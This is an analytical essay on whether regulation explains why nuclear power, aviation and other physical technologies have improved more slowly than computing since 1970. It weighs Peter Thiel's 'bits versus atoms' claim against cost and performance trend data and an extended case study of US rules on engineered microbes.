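# Does regulation explain why nuclear, aerospace and other engineering fields have innovated more slowly than computing?

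## The claim that bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated

Since about 1970, computers have become faster and cheaper at a rate few other technologies have approached. Jason Crawford writes in *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* that over the same period airliners became slightly slower and US nuclear power stalled at about a fifth of the electricity supply. One proposed reason is that governments let people write and sell software largely as they pleased but required permission to build a reactor or sell a new drug. This is the regulation explanation, the claim that differences in regulation are a main cause of the gap in innovation between computing and other engineering fields.

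The claim's best-known advocate is Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was Facebook's first outside investor. He uses "bits" to mean computing and software, and "atoms" to mean physical technologies such as reactors, aircraft and medicines. He has made the claim many times since 2011, with varying confidence, and other writers hold broader, narrower or more cautious versions of it.

### What Thiel has said

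Thiel first described the slowdown at length in *The End of the Future*, an essay that *National Review* published in October 2011. His plainest example is travel, which kept getting faster for some four centuries, first by ship and then by train, car and aircraft, until the supersonic airliner Concorde left service in 2003. He recalls the 1954 promise that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter" and writes that environmentalism and fear of weapons proliferation had defeated the industry long before the Fukushima accident of 2011. He adds that he could not in good conscience encourage an undergraduate to study nuclear engineering.

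Thiel puts only a small share of the blame on regulators in that essay. In a passage included in Richard Ngo and Jeremy Nixon's compilation of his statements, he gives three possible reasons for the shortage of major new drugs, without choosing among them: an intransigent Food and Drug Administration (FDA, the US drug regulator), feckless scientists, and the complexity of human biology. He also credits the state with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, so the essay is hardly a general argument against government.

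Peter Thiel made the claim most bluntly in July 2012, in an onstage debate with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google. In Megan Barnett's *Transcript* (2012) of the debate for *Fortune*, the moderator asks why progress slowed. Thiel warns that such questions immediately turn ideological, then answers as a libertarian that the government "has outlawed technology". He says that getting a drug past the FDA costs $1.3 billion, that supersonic jets are too noisy to be legal, and that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear plant. By his account, only computing and finance were left open. "Outlawed" is accurate for supersonic flight over American land, which was banned, but not for new drugs, which companies still develop and sell at great expense. Schmidt's most substantial reply is that the decades before 1970 had a "huge technological tailwind" that has since weakened, which would explain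 a slowdown without regulation.

Thiel was more specific in a July 2014 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol. He said that no official checked Microsoft's code for safety when Bill Gates started the company in 1975, while a biotech company meets regulators at every stage. He also said that computer science and perhaps petroleum engineering were the only engineering fields doing really well, and that nuclear and aerospace engineering had been "really catastrophic decisions for very talented people to go into". He gave no figures for pay or employment. Bad career prospects are weak evidence about regulation because demand for engineers can fall for other reasons, such as a cut in military spending.

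Kristol then asked whether the physical technologies had run their course. Thiel preferred a cultural explanation, in which people became less ambitious and more afraid of risk. He took the "regulatory double-standard" between bits and atoms as a sign of that change, which makes regulation partly a symptom. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that quotes a similar remark of his from October 2014, ties the double standard to the American environmental laws of around 1970, some of which required a federal assessment before a major project could go ahead. The institute also notes that emissions of six common pollutants fell by 70 per cent between 1970 and 2014, a benefit that bears on whether the rules were worth having but not on whether they slowed innovation.

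The sentence people usually quote comes from a 2015 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. "On a first cut", Thiel said, "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated." He compared the cost of starting a software company, perhaps $100,000, with the cost of getting a new drug through the FDA, something like $1 billion. This is a loose comparison, because it sets the cost of opening a firm that may never sell anything against the cost of finishing a product. Much of the $1 billion would remain without the FDA, since a company would still have to find a molecule that works and would presumably still test it. The cost of the rules is the difference between $1 billion and what the drug would cost without them, which is unknown. Thiel also named hysteresis as a cause, meaning that a history of failure discourages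 people from entering a field and so leads to more failure.

In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, he compared a "nature" explanation (the easy discoveries are gone) with a "nurture" one (the culture became risk-averse, and science became bureaucratic and regulated), and again leaned towards nurture. He assigns regulators a large part of the blame in the industries where he has invested. He says that good ideas for reactors and drugs exist, and that the hard part is getting them through the "regulatory gauntlet". He argues that the universities cannot be the whole problem if a reactor takes 15 years to build instead of two. He also suspects, without citing documents, that the real mandate of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

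Thiel told Kristol and Cowen, and said again in 2026, that the causes were "overdetermined". In philosophy, an event is overdetermined if it has several causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. If the slowdown were overdetermined in that sense, lighter regulation would have made no difference, because the other causes would have slowed progress anyway. Thiel seems to mean only that many factors contributed. Although he is the person most associated with blaming regulation, he treats it as one cause among several in either sense, so the 2012 line about outlawing technology is a poor summary of his view.

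### Others who hold a version of it

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known for work on nanotechnology, goes further than Thiel usually does. In *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, a review of Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, technology-policy researcher Adam Thierer says Hall holds that engineers have been able to build flying cars for most of a century, but that fear of technology, and the rules that followed from it, stopped them. Economists speak of a Great Stagnation since about 1970, which Hall calls the "Great Strangulation". He also blames, among other things, centralised research funding and established firms and academics guarding their territory. According to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022), he attributes the collapse of small private aviation in the United States to a surge of lawsuits, which are distinct from licensing. Jake Seliger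 (2020), in a review also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, thinks a better explanation is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy, and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong.

Thierer's own argument is about whether new technology should be allowed by default. Under what he calls permissionless innovation, people may try new things unless a problem appears. Under the precautionary principle, they must first show that no harm will follow, an approach he sums up as "mother, may I" in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. In *Permissionless Innovation* he predicts that precautionary rules lead to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth, and he credits the American lead in digital technology to the permissive default. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, a 2017 post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, concedes that the precautionary principle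 comes in many varieties and that nobody has produced a widely shared definition of technological harm. Sorting whole industries into one category or the other therefore takes a good deal of judgement.

In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, Jack Devanney blames regulation for the high cost of American reactors. The economist John Cochrane (2021), who put the book on his must-read list, treats nuclear power as a test case for whether growth is slowing because ideas are running out or because of an over-regulated political system.

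Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study and promote technological progress, is the most cautious of the group. He at first doubted that progress had slowed. The three explanations he now favours are the growing burden of regulation, the centralisation of research funding and a culture hostile to progress (Crawford, 2021). He regards them as complementary and does not say how much each contributed.

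Some legal scholars reject the premise that regulation and innovation conflict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which is critical of the urge to legislate, cites Anu Bradford's 2024 argument that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one.

### Innovation, regulation and the learning curve

Innovation means new or better products and processes in use. A reactor design that nobody builds does not count, however clever it is. Researchers measure innovation in four main ways:

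- **Performance** is what the product can do, such as the speed of an aircraft or the calculations a chip performs each second.
- **Cost** is what a unit of the product or its output costs, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity.
- **Patents** count inventions that somebody thought worth protecting, including many that never reach a customer.
- **Productivity** is output per hour worked, or per unit of labour and capital together. It covers whole industries but says little about any one technology.

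A technology can improve on one of these measures and not on another. An airline seat, for example, can get cheaper for decades while the aircraft gets no faster. Thiel uses speed for aviation, the oil price for energy and, in the debate with Schmidt, median American wages for the economy as a whole. Wages are the least direct of the three because they depend on much besides technology.

Regulation also takes several forms. *Prior approval* means a regulator must agree before anyone may build, sell or use a product, as with a reactor licence or an aircraft type certificate (the official finding that a design is safe to fly). An outright ban, like the one on supersonic flight over land, is in effect prior approval that is always refused. A *performance standard* sets a result, such as a maximum noise level, and leaves the method to the firm. *Liability after harm* lets firms sell first and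 makes them pay in court if someone is hurt. *General business rules*, on tax, employment or accounting, apply to nearly everyone, including Microsoft in 1975.

The claim that bits were unregulated is therefore true only in a limited sense. Software firms mostly did not need prior approval for their products, but they were still subject to the law, and Thiel himself told Kristol that PayPal had faced regulatory challenges in its early years. The distinction between prior approval and other legal constraints also affects which reforms would help. If Hall is right that lawsuits ruined small aviation, faster certification alone would not have saved it.

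Hall's central complaint is that regulation "clobbered the learning curve". The learning curve is the pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant share each time cumulative output doubles. In symbols,

cost = C1 × x^(−b)

where x is the number of units produced so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that says how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the share saved at each doubling, called the learning rate, is

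learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Cochrane gives 10 to 25 per cent as the typical learning rate. At 20 per cent, b is about 0.32, and the 1,024th unit, ten doublings after the first, costs about 11 per cent as much as the first.

A rule can keep costs high by adding cost to every unit, which lifts the whole curve, or by holding down the number of units made, so that the industry stops moving along the curve. But a difference in production volume can also create a large cost gap between bits and atoms, even if regulation is the same. A thousand units is about ten doublings and a billion is about thirty. At the same 20 per cent learning rate, a product made by the billion ends up at roughly a tenth of one per cent of its starting cost.

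### The argument in five premises

Thiel and the others seldom lay the claim out step by step. Put in order, it needs the following.

1. **Gap.** Computing has innovated faster than nuclear power, aerospace and most other engineering since about 1970, on a measure that makes sense for both sides.
2. **Difference in rules.** The slower fields faced heavier rules than computing did, and the rules were in place early enough to matter. A rule that arrived after a field had already stalled cannot have stalled it.
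3. **Causal effect.** The rules reduced innovation. It is not enough that heavy rules and slow progress occur together, because danger could produce both. Reactors and airliners can kill many people at once, which invites regulation and would also make careful engineers slow.
4. **Size.** The reduction was large enough to account for the gap, or at least for most of it.
5. **Persistence.** Past failure keeps a field stagnant, even if the original cause weakens. Thiel's hysteresis belongs here, and so does learned helplessness, a term from psychology for giving up after bad outcomes one could not control.

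The persistence premise is less essential than the other premises. Where rules are as heavy now as they were in 1980, they could explain continued stagnation without it. The premise is needed where rules have loosened but progress has not returned. It can also weaken the regulation explanation, because if a temporary shock can hold a field back for decades, that shock might have been an accident or a collapse in demand, and regulators might have played only a small part.

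### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the claim is that regulation slowed these fields somewhat. Crawford's list of three causes commits him to about this much. The strong version is that more than half of the gap between the physical fields and computing would not exist if they had worked under computing's rules since 1970. Thiel's 2012 remarks and Hall's "Great Strangulation" imply something like this, and Devanney makes the strong claim only about nuclear power.

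The weak version is hard to refute, since almost any licence takes some time and money. Studies of similar firms under stricter and looser rules would count against it if they found no difference in what the firms invented, or found that the stricter rules prompted more invention. A case in which a government lifted a major restriction and saw no effect for many years would also count against it. A believer in hysteresis could answer that the damage outlasts the rule, but that answer is useful only if he can explain how the damage lasts and for roughly how long.

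The strong version is much easier to challenge. It would be weakened if a field had slowed before its rules tightened or had stalled just as badly in countries with lighter rules, or if physical industries that needed no prior approval had also fallen far behind computing. It would also be weakened if computing owed its pace mainly to something the other fields lack. In 2012 Schmidt pointed to the obvious candidate, Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. If designers of wings and reactors had nothing comparable, no licensing reform would have let them keep up. Evidence that a regulator delayed one plant by five years supports the weak version but does little to support the strong one.

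How much regulation could explain also depends on what the slower fields are compared with. Computing performance has grown many thousandfold, so almost any other field looks stagnant beside it, and it is hard to believe that regulation explains most of so large a gap. The gap is smaller when a field is compared with its own pace before 1970, and regulation could plausibly explain a larger share of it. Thiel's best examples, the end of rising travel speeds and the failure of nuclear electricity to become cheap, compare fields with their own past, although the slogan about bits and atoms suggests a comparison with computing.

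## How large the gap in progress is

Computing has improved far faster than most physical technologies since 1970, so the first premise is broadly right. But some physical technologies have kept up with computer chips, while many have improved slowly and a few have got worse.

### Fifty years of compounding

Modest differences in yearly growth become very large over half a century. Suppose one technology doubles its performance every two years, the pace of Moore's law, while another improves by 2 per cent a year. In 50 years the first goes through 25 doublings:

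2^25 ≈ 33.6 million

Over the same period the second improves by a factor of

1.02^50 ≈ 2.7

The first ends up about 12.5 million times as large as the second. Real chips have stayed close to the first path. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would have brought that to 77 billion by 2021, when Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip, had 57 billion.

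These numbers are a problem for the strong version of the regulation explanation, in which rules account for more than half of the gap. The most lenient way to halve the gap is to take the midpoint between the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the field that grew by 2 per cent a year would have had to grow by about 20 per cent a year under computing's rules, and would now be some 9,500 times better than in 1970. It is hard to think of an ordinary measure on which an airliner or a reactor could improve that much.

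Comparing a field with its own past gives a much smaller gap than comparing it with computing. If a field's growth slowed in 1970 from 4 per cent a year to 2 per cent, the field would be 2.7 times better after 50 years instead of 7.1 times.

### Improvement rates across many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs for 62 technologies over spans of 10 to 39 years. They found that exponential improvement is common. The costs of many products, including beer, fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, and information technology differs only in how fast its costs fall. This contradicts a remark they quote from Bill Gates, that people have been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", meaning that exponential improvement is rare outside information technology.

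Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give rates for 66 technologies, drawn mostly from the same database and converted here from logarithms to percentages. Costs fell by about 39 per cent a year for transistors, 36 per cent for memory chips and 44 per cent for hard disks, compared with just under 10 per cent for solar modules and about 4 per cent for Danish wind turbines. DNA sequencing, which is laboratory work with physical machines and reagents, had the fastest fall in the set, at 57 per cent a year.

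The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose instead. Farmer and Lafond's table implies an increase of about 14 per cent a year over 20 years of data, which would be a twelvefold rise, but their text describes a rise of two or three times. An average yearly change depends only on the first and last observations, so one unusually cheap or expensive plant at either end can distort it. I would not rely on the 14 per cent figure, but the upward direction is clear enough.

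Unit cost is a crude measure of progress. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so a backup cooling system counts only as an added cost. Nagy and colleagues also chose technologies for which data existed and left out any whose basic unit had changed too much to compare.

Christopher Magee's group at MIT tracked performance instead, such as the power an engine delivers per dollar. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 kinds of technology and found that performance rose exponentially in all of them. The model is

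performance after t years = starting performance × e^(kt)

where k is the improvement rate and performance doubles every 0.693/k years. The rates below are a selection from those that Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, reprint. The doubling times follow from the formula.

| Technology | Rate k, per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 |
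| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 47.5% | 1.5 |
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| LED lighting | 36.2% | 1.9 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 |
| Aircraft transport | 12.2% | 5.7 |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 7.3 |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 9.9 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12.2 |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22.4 |

The fast group includes many physical devices, such as MRI scanners and LEDs. Most of the fast technologies carry, store or collect information, whereas the slow ones mostly convert energy or move heavy things. The aircraft figure is surprisingly high and probably reflects the industry's early decades, when aircraft were getting both bigger and faster, so it is poor evidence about the period since 1970.

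A much wider survey, Singh, Triulzi and Magee's *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), found a similar pattern across 1,757 technologies. More than 60 per cent of them improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5 per cent a year, and the 20 fastest all involve software. The survey estimated these rates from patterns in patents, using a method fitted to the known rates of 30 technologies, so most of the figures are extrapolations.

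### Physical technologies before 1970

Most physical technologies were already improving much more slowly than chips before the regulations that Thiel complains about. According to figures from Magee's group in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), the piston-engine power that a dollar could buy rose by 7.1 per cent a year from 1896 to 1971, doubling about every ten years. In Farmer and Lafond's chemical data, which end by 1972, most costs fell by 2 to 10 per cent a year. Fossil fuels improved even less, and coal now costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

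Whether these fields then slowed down is harder to establish. Nintil's *no great technological stagnation*, a blog post that uses an earlier dataset by Magee and Heebyung Koh, argues that some energy technologies have levelled off but that there was no general slowdown from the 1970s. The answer can also depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn, whose yield rose by a steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008. Because the yield itself was growing, its annual growth rate fell from 1.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

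### Solar panels, batteries and AI

Solar power is the best example of a physical technology that kept improving for decades. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price fell by a factor of 2,330, or nearly 13 per cent a year. It has since fallen faster. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, a fall of about 17 per cent a year from 2013, before adjusting for inflation. Panels are only part of the cost of solar power, and the cost of installing and connecting them has fallen more slowly.

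Computing has meanwhile pulled further ahead because of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standardised test, has fallen 13-fold a year. The group based this on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

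Roodman and Bye describe this as six times faster than the fall in the cost of computation, 18 times faster than for lithium batteries and 54 times faster than for electricity in the century up to 1973. These seem to be ratios of logarithmic rates. If so, computation has become about 35 per cent cheaper each year, batteries about 13 per cent and electricity, before 1973, less than 5 per cent. Few technologies have changed daily life more than electricity, so a technology can have an enormous effect even if its cost falls slowly.

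The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT, estimates that prices fall between five- and tenfold a year. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, and AI companies may be selling some of their services at a loss. AI can't explain much of the gap since 1970, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the trend only from 2023. But falling AI prices make other fields look even slower relative to computing than they did when Thiel first made the comparison.

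### What airliners improved at

Thiel's favourite example is the airliner, and he is right that its cruising speed has barely changed. A Boeing 707 of the 1960s and a Boeing 787 of the 2010s both cruise at around 900 kilometres an hour.

The fuel efficiency of air travel improved slowly but steadily. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that to move the same load the same distance, new jets in 2019 burned about 41 per cent less fuel than new jets in 1970, or about 1 per cent less each year. American airlines also filled more of their seats, going from about half in 1970 to about 85 per cent in 2019. Together the two changes would cut fuel per passenger by roughly 65 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year, although fuller aircraft owe more to pricing and booking systems than to aircraft design.

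Safety improved much faster. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, calculates that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, halving roughly every nine years. On this measure, aviation improved about as fast as batteries did in Magee's data.

*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to a 2025 interview with Thiel, argues that gains like these should count because small advances accumulate into large ones, and that Thiel notices only the spectacular kind. The safety gains support that argument better than the fuel savings, which come to less than a factor of three over half a century. But the 39-fold improvement in safety slightly overstates the industry's progress. The risk was already low in the 1970s, so the improvement amounts to fewer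 than three deaths avoided per million boardings, and a traveller might reasonably have preferred flights that took half as long.

Counting safety as progress also complicates the argument about regulation. If the rules helped improve safety, some of the innovation that seems to be missing took the form of safety improvements that regulators asked for.

### Productivity

Productivity figures cover whole industries, so they don't depend on hand-picked examples. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.8 per cent from 1973 to 2019. If the earlier pace had continued, an hour of work in 2019 would have produced over 50 per cent more than it did. This is good evidence of a general slowdown, but it doesn't show which technologies were responsible.

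Among individual industries, construction has the worst record. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that inflation-adjusted output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled. They suspected a measurement error, but the number of houses built per worker had also stagnated or declined. Computer and electronics manufacturing is at the other extreme and has far outpaced the rest of manufacturing.

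Part of that margin comes from how statisticians measure output. They treat a faster computer as more output, even if it sells for the same price as last year's model. For airlines they mainly count passengers and distance, so a safer flight doesn't count as more output. Official productivity figures therefore overstate the difference between computing and aviation, though no plausible correction would eliminate that difference.

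### Pay and jobs for engineers

In 2014 Thiel called nuclear and aerospace engineering catastrophic choices for talented people. Pay data offer little support for this claim. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median aerospace engineer earned about $135,000 in 2024, the median software developer about $133,000 and the median nuclear engineer about $128,000. Mechanical and civil engineers earned about $100,000, which is noticeably less but not catastrophically low.

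Critics of Thiel have made this point about salaries, and his defenders have a fair reply. Average pay covers only people who found and kept a job in the field. An aerospace engineer who could not find one and became a programmer counts as a software developer, and people seem to move in that direction much more often than in the other. The United States also has far more software developers (about 1.7 million) than aerospace engineers (roughly 70,000) or nuclear engineers (about 15,000).

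The defenders also point to the chance of outsized success, which medians don't reflect and which matters to the ambitious people Thiel had in mind. A programmer can start a company with little more than a laptop, but Elon Musk put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX, the rocket company he founded in 2002, and no new graduate could have done that.

So "catastrophic" is wrong about pay but closer to the truth about job openings and the odds of getting rich. In aerospace, though, employment at American manufacturers roughly halved between 1990 and 2004 largely because the Cold War ended and the government bought fewer weapons. Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. Thiel named petroleum engineering as the possible exception, but the price of oil fell by more than half within about six months of his interview, and oil companies began laying people off.

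J. Doyne Farmer, who worked on both cost datasets, gives similar advice for a different reason. In an article quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), he says he would not recommend nuclear engineering to anybody. He was talking about the technology's future, and a long record of rising costs is better evidence about that than a salary survey.

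### Which fields stagnated

Airliner speed and American construction have stagnated, and nuclear electricity in the United States became more expensive. Engines, electric motors and aircraft fuel use kept improving by 1 to 6 per cent a year, which is slow compared with computer chips but fairly normal for machinery, even before 1970. Solar panels and batteries improved faster, at roughly 7 to 17 per cent a year depending on the measure and the period. LEDs, medical scanners, DNA sequencing and optical fibre improved about as fast as computer processors, and some improved faster.

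The first premise therefore holds for nuclear power and, on speed and fuel, for airliners, but not for physical technology in general. The exceptions don't fit well with a simple explanation based on the need for permission. Nobody needs a licence to design a better electric motor, yet motors took about 22 years to double in performance, while MRI scanners, which need FDA clearance before sale in the United States, took a year and a half.

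## How rules can slow innovation and how they can speed it up

Requiring permission does not always hold a technology back, as the MRI scanner shows. The effect depends on how much the permission costs, how long it takes to get, how predictable the decision is, and whether buyers would have trusted the product without it.

The regulation of genetically engineered microbes illustrates most of the ways rules can slow a field. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of them under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976 to deal with industrial chemicals.

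### Compliance costs

An application costs roughly the same however well the product sells. If approval costs $5 million, that is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a product with $1 billion in sales, but half the revenue for one with $10 million. Large companies also have staff who regularly file applications. According to *Biotechnology* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office report on microbes for cleaning up waste, the chemical industry has long had the resources to meet the requirements of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), but universities and small developers may not.

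If compliance costs are the main obstacle, small firms should drop out of a field before large ones, and products with small markets should disappear first. A large firm with a large market might be barely affected.

### Delay and uncertainty

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because investors could have earned a return on it in the meantime. The standard formula is

present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

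where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. At 10 per cent, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents now.

Suppose a company must spend $100 million now on a product that would earn $30 million a year for 15 years, starting next year. Regulation might delay those earnings by five years, leave the product with only a 50 per cent chance of approval, or do both.

| Case | Expected earnings, present value | Value after the $100 million cost |
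|---|---|---|
| No delay, certain approval | $228 million | $128 million |
| Five-year delay, certain approval | $142 million | $42 million |
| No delay, 50% chance of approval | $114 million | $14 million |
| Five-year delay, 50% chance of approval | $71 million | −$29 million |

The company would accept either the delay or the risk alone, but it drops the project because it faces both, even though the application is free in this example.

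If the company could spend $40 million now and hold back the other $60 million, for a factory say, until it had approval, the project would still be worth about $12 million in the worst case. Approval rules therefore do the most damage when a firm must commit most of its money before the regulator decides. The example also overstates the damage a little, because a careful company would spend part of those five years testing anyway, and some of the products a regulator turns down would have failed or hurt someone.

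ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review from a Washington think tank, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Policy uncertainty is doubt about what the rules will be. Compliance uncertainty is doubt about whether a product meets the existing rules, or how long it will take to find out. TSCA creates a lot of compliance uncertainty. For instance, EPA asks how long a microbe will survive outdoors, but GAO found that the agency has set no limit on how long is acceptable. Richard Engler described a similar problem with chemicals in his 2026 Senate testimony for a chemical industry coalition, *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, where he complained that the law leaves unclear how certain EPA must be about a risk.

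Developers and EPA disagree about how long reviews take. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA told GAO that it ended a project on cleanup microbes partly because of long reviews at several agencies. EPA officials replied that they consistently meet their deadlines of 60 days for a field trial and 90 days for a commercial notice. EPA's *TSCA Biotechnology Notifications Status For Cases Reviewed Prior to June 22, 2016*, a table that goes back to fiscal year 1998, mostly supports that claim, although three cases took more than a year. Both sides could be right if developers lose most of their time preparing applications or dealing with the other agencies.

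If delay is the problem, we would expect investors to avoid projects that are slow to earn money and favour fields where products reach customers quickly. If the problem is uncertainty, investment should pick up once a regulator publishes clear criteria, even strict ones.

### Limits on trial and error

Thierer, following Hall, argues that precautionary rules stop firms from learning through their mistakes. The learning curve gives an idea of how much this could matter. At a 20 per cent learning rate, ten doublings of output (1,024 units) bring cost down to about 11 per cent of the start, but three doublings (8 units) bring it down only to

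0.8^3 ≈ 51 per cent of the start

If a rule stops the industry at its eighth unit, the cost per unit stays nearly five times what it would have been at the 1,024th. Outsiders might reasonably conclude from the high cost that the technology was never any good.

This assumes that the 20 per cent rate would have held for another seven doublings, and that customers would have bought the other 1,016 units. If the rate had dropped to 5 per cent after the third doubling, costs would have fallen only to 36 per cent of their starting level. Nobody can measure the learning rate of unbuilt units. The same kind of assumption is needed for Peter Lang's 2017 estimate that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth as much by 2015. Marginal Revolution's *No Doing, No Learning* cites that estimate.

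If the problem is lost learning, costs should stop falling when output stops and start falling again when firms resume building. Lost learning alone cannot explain costs that rise while firms are still building.

A rule can also require information that only a trial would provide. Experts told GAO that EPA wants to know how a microbe will spread before allowing its release, but that this is hard to predict without releasing it. EPA officials said laboratory results or published studies are enough. Large enclosed test sites that imitate outdoor conditions would help, but few exist.

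### Approval tied to a fixed design

A software company can change its product every week, but a manufacturer whose approval covers one exact design may have to apply again after a small improvement. This gives it a reason to save up changes or leave the design alone. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, describes this problem in *Modernizing Microbial Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). Developers now need to test 20 to 30 similar strains of a microbe, and the commission wants EPA to let one notice cover more of them and to allow minor genetic changes afterwards. EPA already accepts some grouped notices. In 2007, for example, one company filed for six acid-producing organisms together.

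Under such rules, we would expect updates to be rare and large, and old designs to stay in production long after engineers know how to improve them. We would also expect parts that need no new approval to improve faster than parts that do.

### Incumbents who shape the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. An established firm might support an expensive test that its own products have already passed. What Hall calls the Machiavelli effect is less deliberate. As Thierer explains it, people who do well under existing arrangements fight hard against a new one, while those who might gain from it support it only weakly.

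If incumbents are shaping the rules, we would expect them to lobby for stricter entry requirements and keep their market share afterwards. Market share alone is poor evidence, because high compliance costs would also leave a few large firms in control. Two enzyme makers, Novozymes and Danisco (including Genencor, which Danisco bought), filed at least 43 of the 119 commercial notices in EPA's table. The rules may have caused this concentration, but few companies made industrial enzymes in the first place.

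### Engineered microbes and invisible losses

Niko McCarty tells the history of the microbe rules in *All the microbes you can't have* (Works in Progress, 2026). In 1983 a company called AGS applied to release bacteria from which it had removed a gene that helps ice form, hoping to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued. The field trial, on strawberries in California, did not begin until 1987. Activists then uprooted about 2,000 of the 2,400 plants.

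White House staff and agency lawyers had decided that engineered microbes needed no new law, because genomes are made of chemicals and the Toxic Substances Control Act already covered new chemicals. EPA now reviews microbes that are "intergeneric", meaning they combine genetic material from different genera, which are groups of related species. This category is a rough guide to danger, because genes also move between genera naturally. McCarty cites a study that found such transfers in about a third of 93,000 microbial genomes. The rule can also discourage caution. Chemla, Sweeney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design and regulation of engineered bacteria for environmental release* that some techniques for controlling released microbes bring more regulatory scrutiny.

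McCarty describes microbes that detect buried explosives, and others that extract rare earth metals 73 per cent faster than the natural strain. He writes that researchers filed more than 240 applications between 1987 and 2018, and only a few won approval for widespread use. In Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok uses the case to explain why such losses attract so little attention. Drivers get angry when a regulation raises the price of petrol, but nobody misses an industry that never existed. With nuclear power, economists can at least study the costs of the reactors that were built. Tabarrok adds that the first product is rarely the best, so blocking it also prevents the much better fifth one from being developed.

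The same invisibility makes the claim hard to check. Most things that work in a laboratory never become products, whatever the rules, so a list of promising microbes is a poor measure of how many products the rules prevented.

The figure of 240 applications is also misleading. EPA dropped 112 of the 119 commercial notices in its table from review, which left the companies free to go ahead. Most were for microbes that make enzymes, fuels or chemicals, usually inside closed tanks. EPA also approved 30 of the 33 applications for field trials. McCarty is therefore wrong about factories when he says that development of microbes under the law "has frozen". He also says that EPA keeps the applications private, but the agency offers non-confidential copies of commercial notices on request, although the company or the strain is hidden in many of the table's entries.

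A high approval rate doesn't prove that the rules are harmless, because developers who expect trouble may never apply. Developers submitted only 33 applications for field trials in more than 18 years.

### Other reasons for the shortage of products

Engineered microbes often survive poorly outdoors, and they can lose their useful traits. In one experiment that McCarty mentions, a population of laboratory *E. coli* fell 100,000-fold in soil within eight days. *Environmental Applications of GM Microorganisms* (Eckerstorfer, Dolezel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when bacteria are altered to supply crops with nitrogen, mutants that grow faster and supply less of it can gradually replace them.

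The market is also weak, at least for cleanup. Polluters often pay little for the waste they leave behind, GAO's experts said, and few factories could make enough microbes for a large site. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, some microbes may need only one application to work for years, which would limit repeat sales. Public unease may also put off investors.

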